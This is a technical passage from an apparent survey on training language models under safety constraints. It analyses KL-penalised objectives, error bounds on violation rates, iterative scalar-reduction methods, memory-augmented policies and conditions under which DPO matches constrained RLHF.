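A second theorem concerns risk aversion. Someone might prefer a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average. Economists usually model this by applying a curve to the total, so that each extra unit is worth less than the last. The value of the next gain then depends on the total so far, which the current state may not contain. Skalse and Abate prove that a reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot represent this kind of risk aversion for every possible sequence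 of events. Their proof assumes that each step's reward counts for at least half as much as the previous step's.

This second theorem matters less for language models. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that it can fail in a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state. Text generation is tree-shaped because the state is the text so far, so a reward model that scores a finished answer can apply any curve the developer chooses. The theorem about weighted sums still applies to expected scores, but it doesn't cover the KL-penalised objective, which isn't linear in the policy.

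### How errors carry over with a KL penalty

The KL penalty removes the ties, so with the right multipliers π_λ* is the only optimal policy, and it meets every limit on average. The penalty also limits the harm from a small training error. If a policy falls short of the best penalised objective by δ, as with finite networks, its KL divergence from π_λ* is δ/β, so by Pinsker's inequality their violation rates differ by at most √(δ/(2β)).

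The same bound applies to the expected value of any cost between 0 and 1. It also holds when δ is an average over prompts, because the average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average. Therefore

E[cᵢ] ≤ dᵢ + √(δ/(2β)) for every criterion i.

With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the difference can be about 7 percentage points, so a model limited to violating a criterion in 10% of its answers could violate it in up to 17%. To keep the excess within one percentage point, δ would have to be at most 0.00002. The same bound applies to all the criteria at once, however many there are.

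Pinsker's inequality somewhat overestimates the worst case here. In the exact worst case for the same β and δ, a 10% violation rate rises to about 14.5%. A 1% rate rises by less, to 2.7%, but that is nearly three times the limit.

The bound gets weaker as β shrinks, and once δ exceeds 2β it allows any violation rate. Errors in the multipliers also matter more when β is small. If the optimal policy gives A 10% of the time and the developer sets λ₁ 0.05 too low, the rate rises to 10.5% at β = 1, 15.5% at β = 0.1, and 94% at β = 0.01.

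Even when δ is small, the scalar objective can also rank an unsafe policy well above a safe one. In the original example with β = 1, a policy that gives A, B, C and D with probabilities of 12%, 10%, 52% and 26% breaks a limit but falls short of the optimum by only 0.002. "Always C" breaks no limit and falls short by 0.63.

In principle, a developer can estimate δ, because the best penalised value depends on log Z, and responses from the reference policy are enough to estimate log Z. However, estimates of log Z from limited samples are too low on average, which makes the model look closer to optimal than it is. An error of 0.00002 would also be hard to distinguish from sampling noise.

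### Solving a sequence of scalar problems

Another approach is to solve many scalar problems and combine their solutions. Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019) do this with an iterative algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*. They start from a list of measurements, such as the rate at which a robot hits rocks, and a convex set of acceptable values for their averages.

1. Choose a weight for each measurement.
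2. Use any ordinary reinforcement-learning method to find a policy that does well on the weighted sum.
3. Measure what that policy actually does.
4. Adjust the weights to put more pressure on whichever requirements the policy failed.

The output is a mixed policy, which picks one of the policies from these rounds at random at the start of each task. Miryoosefi and colleagues prove that its average measurements come as close to the acceptable set as any policy's can, plus an error of roughly

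B/√T + ε₀ + 2ε₁.

Here T is the number of rounds, B depends on the size of the measurements, ε₀ is the error in solving each scalar problem, and ε₁ is the error in measuring each policy. An ε₀ of 0.001 therefore adds only about 0.001 to the final distance, even without a KL penalty. If the solver returns "always A" when there is a tie, the algorithm measures a violation rate of 100% and raises the penalty on A for the next round.

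Convergence is slow, though. If B is 1, the first term is still 0.1 after 100 rounds and takes 10,000 rounds to reach 0.01. The algorithm can save time by reusing earlier policies that do well enough under the new weights. If even a well-trained policy fails on some weighted sum, the algorithm can report that no policy meets the requirements. To maximise a reward as well, the developer treats a minimum reward as another requirement and finds the highest achievable minimum by binary search.

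In a small grid world, the algorithm kept the probability of hitting a rock below 20% and earned about as much reward as a method that adjusts Lagrange multipliers. It could also enforce a requirement to spread visits over the grid, which the multiplier method couldn't do. The experiment was small, but it confirms that the approach can handle constraints beyond a separate upper limit on each cost.

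The idea goes back to a theorem that David Blackwell published in 1956 about repeated games with vector payoffs. *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan, 2010) illustrates it with a simple game. You choose a number x between 0 and 1, your opponent chooses y, and you want the two to match. No single x matches every y. But if you copy your opponent's previous move each time, your average move and your opponent's differ by at most 1/T after T rounds.

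Blackwell proved that a player can make the average payoff approach a closed convex target if, for every half-space that contains the target, the player has a strategy that guarantees a payoff in that half-space. Each half-space limits one weighted sum of the payoff's components, so finding a strategy for it is a scalar problem. Abernethy and colleagues show how to convert any algorithm for Blackwell's problem into a "no-regret" learner, and vice versa. A no-regret learner's average loss approaches that of the best fixed decision in hindsight. Miryoosefi and colleagues use such a learner to adjust the weights in the weighted sum.

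Similar methods appear elsewhere in reinforcement learning. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) also averages the policies from each round, and stops when upper and lower bounds on the solution's value are close enough. *Active Exploration via Experiment Design in Markov Chains* (2022) handles curved objectives by using the objective's gradient as the reward in each round.

Mixed policies are an awkward way to meet a safety limit. In the four-response example, one conversation in ten would go to a policy that always gives A. The average would meet the limit exactly, but a user given that policy could see repeated violations.

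### Sequences of scalar problems for language models

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, apply the idea to RLHF. They define the target as all the combinations of average scores z₁, …, zₙ for which

(α₁z₁ᵖ + … + αₙzₙᵖ)^(1/p) ≥ c, with p ≤ 1.

The α's are weights that add to one. Setting p = 1 gives the ordinary weighted sum, and as p falls towards −∞, only the lowest score counts. In each round, the algorithm finds the point in the target set closest to the average scores so far. The direction towards that point gives the weights for the next scalar problem.

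Because of the KL penalty, each scalar problem takes little compute to solve. If the developer already has one trained model for each criterion, they can find the best policy for the weighted sum without further training. They raise each model's probabilities to the power of its weight, multiply the results together and rescale.

Xiong and Singh prove that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√M and 1/√T, where M is the number of comparisons for each criterion and T the number of rounds. The constants depend on how well the data cover each criterion. In the version that collects new comparisons during training, they also grow with exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

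They tested a practical version on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, using seven rounds and p = 0.5. With equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness, it ended 0.015 from the target, compared with 0.078 and 0.103 for two methods that use fixed weights. With harmlessness and humour, it was only slightly closer than the better of these methods (0.720 against 0.723). The comparison favours the new method because it is designed to minimise distance from the target.

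Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, consider objectives in strict order of priority, each with a threshold beyond which further improvement doesn't matter. The developer can first solve a problem with only the most important threshold as a constraint, then add the others one at a time until no policy can meet them all. This reduces the original problem to a series of constrained problems, each of which can then be reduced to one or more scalar problems.

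### Giving the policy a memory

The agent that moves between three places doesn't need to choose its moves at random if it can remember where it has been. If it repeats the route R₀, R₁, R₁, R₀, R₂, R₂, it spends exactly a third of its time in each place.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues provide this memory by adding the multipliers to what the agent observes. During training, the agent learns how to act for every combination of multipliers. After deployment, the multipliers keep changing, as they do in the primal–dual loop. Switching between settings solves the problem, which no single setting can do. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the agent meets every requirement in the long run with probability one, and that its loss of reward is at most proportional to the step size of the multiplier updates. The proof assumes bounded rewards, unbiased measurements and at least one policy that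 exceeds every requirement.

In a larger test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs. An ordinary primal–dual method also meets such requirements on average if it keeps learning after deployment, but it reacts slowly. On the three-place task, its policy changed about 8,000 rounds after the multiplier passed the critical value.

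A chatbot could use the same trick to meet a limit on its average violation rate. In the example without a KL penalty, each A would raise the multiplier by nine times as much as each other answer lowers it, so the chatbot would give A to about every tenth user. Whether a particular user got A would depend on what the chatbot had told other users. But few developers would want a chatbot that breaks a safety rule whenever the limit leaves room for another violation.

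Memory is more useful for limiting the total cost of a single long task. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, let the agent see the cost it has accumulated so far. If the total exceeds a limit D, the agent pays a penalty of λ times the total. They prove that the probability of exceeding D is at most α if

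λ ≥ (best reward with no limit − best reward when no task may exceed D) / (αD).

The agent's penalty is at least λD on every task where it goes over the limit. If it went over with a probability above α, its expected penalty would exceed αλD. When αλD is at least the gap between the best reward overall and the best reward within the limit, the agent would do better to stay within the limit every time. For example, if those two rewards are 10 and 6, D is 2 and α is 5%, then λ = 40 is enough.

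This guarantees a safe policy but not the best one within the limit. Jiang and colleagues also prove that, with slightly different penalties, the optimal policy is the best one for some limit on the probability of going over D. But λ determines that limit, so the developer can't choose the limit directly.

The same argument works for single responses. Subtract a penalty M from the reward of every unsafe response, and suppose training comes within δ of the best penalised objective. The probability of an unsafe response is then at most (G + δ)/M, where G is the gap between the best objective with no limits and the best one with no unsafe responses. In the original four-response example, G is ln 4 ≈ 1.39, so a penalty of 100 keeps unsafe responses to about 1.4% if δ is small. The bound holds without a KL penalty, so excessive penalties can also protect against ties, but they make the policy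 less helpful. Without a KL penalty, the policy becomes "always C", with an average reward of 0.69 instead of 0.84.

### When DPO and RLHF agree

So far, training has meant maximising a KL-penalised reward. A developer who uses DPO also needs the DPO loss to have the same optimum. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that this holds only under a condition that people had overlooked. For every pair in the data, the optimal RLHF policy must give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. This requires

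log(π_ref(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)) > −(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))/β.

The condition fails if the reference policy favours the rejected response so strongly that the reward can't make up the difference. Yang and colleagues claim that the two methods then optimise fundamentally different objectives.

An example with a safety limit shows that this claim is too strong. Suppose a prompt has one safe and one unsafe response, β = 1, and the reference policy gives the unsafe one 5% of the time. The unsafe response is more helpful by ln 19, so a policy trained without a limit would give it 50% of the time. Limiting it to 10% requires a multiplier of ln 9. After this penalty, the unsafe response still has the higher reward, by ln(19/9) ≈ 0.75, so it wins 68% of Bradley–Terry comparisons. Yet the optimal policy gives it only 10% of the time, which violates the condition.

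DPO nevertheless finds the right policy. It multiplies the reference odds of 1 to 19 by 19/9, which gives odds of 1 to 9, or a probability of 10%. Yang and colleagues' own equations imply the same result whenever the labels have exact Bradley–Terry probabilities.

They do establish that DPO trains a model to improve on its reference policy, so the loss can fall while the model still gives the rejected response more often than the preferred one. They add that training can get stuck there because the gradient fades. The gradient does fade, but gradually. The gradient weight on a pair starts at 0.5 whatever the reference policy is. With β = 0.1 and a preferred response that starts out e²⁰ times less likely than the rejected one, the weight is still 0.12 when the two become equally likely.

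Their remedy adds a constraint that pushes the preferred response above the rejected one. This makes sense when the labels show which response people want to see. Applying it to labels from a reward that already includes a safety penalty would be a mistake, though they don't propose doing so. In the example, it would push the unsafe response above 50%.

### Conditions for a chain of reductions

A method such as MoCAN, which calculates the multipliers and then trains with DPO, relies on several successive reductions, each with its own conditions.

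1. Turning the limits into one reward requires a KL penalty, a policy strictly within every limit, and multipliers calculated for the same reference policy and prompts.
2. Turning the reward into comparisons requires winners drawn at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities. If the higher-scoring response always won in the last example, DPO's optimum would be unsafe 100% of the time, even with the right multiplier.
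3. Turning the comparisons into a policy requires data that link all the responses the model might give, and a network that can represent the optimum.
4. Applying the result to a real model requires a bound on how far training fell short, and the DPO loss is a poor guide to this.

The loss is a poor guide to the violation rate. Suppose β is 0.1 in the last example and the rewards are a tenth as large, so the optimal policy is unchanged. If the violation rate doubles from 10% to 20%, the average loss rises only from 0.6925 to 0.6933, which a developer watching the training curve would probably not notice.

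### Which problems reduce

The table assumes that some policy stays strictly within every limit, and that the costs and rewards are known. It also assumes that every policy is available, except in the row on finite networks.

| Problem | Is the right policy among the optima? | Do all optima meet the limits? | Can the developer find the reward first? | Do near-optimal policies nearly meet the limits? |
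|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average limits, with a KL penalty | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the dual function | Yes, to within √(δ/(2β)) |
| Average limits, no KL penalty | Yes | Not if the best policy must mix safe and unsafe behaviour | Yes | No |
| Average limits, finite network | Not always | Not always | Not always | Not in general |
| Ban on unsafe responses, finite penalty M | No, but close for large M with a KL penalty | Nearly, for large M | Yes | Yes, at most (G + δ)/M are unsafe |
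| Convex target for averages, sequence of rewards | Yes, as a mixture | The mixture does, approximately | Yes, during training | Yes, the errors add up |
| Limit on the chance of a high total cost, with memory | For some limit, but not a chosen one | Yes, for a large enough penalty | Yes, from bounds on the reward | Yes, for a large enough penalty |

A proof that training minimises a scalar loss therefore doesn't show that the model is safe. With a KL penalty and the right multipliers, it can only show that each average cost is at most its limit plus √(δ/(2β)), provided that the cost models are accurate, the prompts in use resemble those in training, and the policy's penalised objective is within δ of the best achievable.

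A developer can use this bound by training to a stricter limit. With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.0002, the excess is at most 3.2 percentage points, so multipliers calculated for a limit of 6.8% would guarantee an average rate of at most 10%. But nobody can measure δ precisely for a large model, so the developer would still need to test the violation rate directly.
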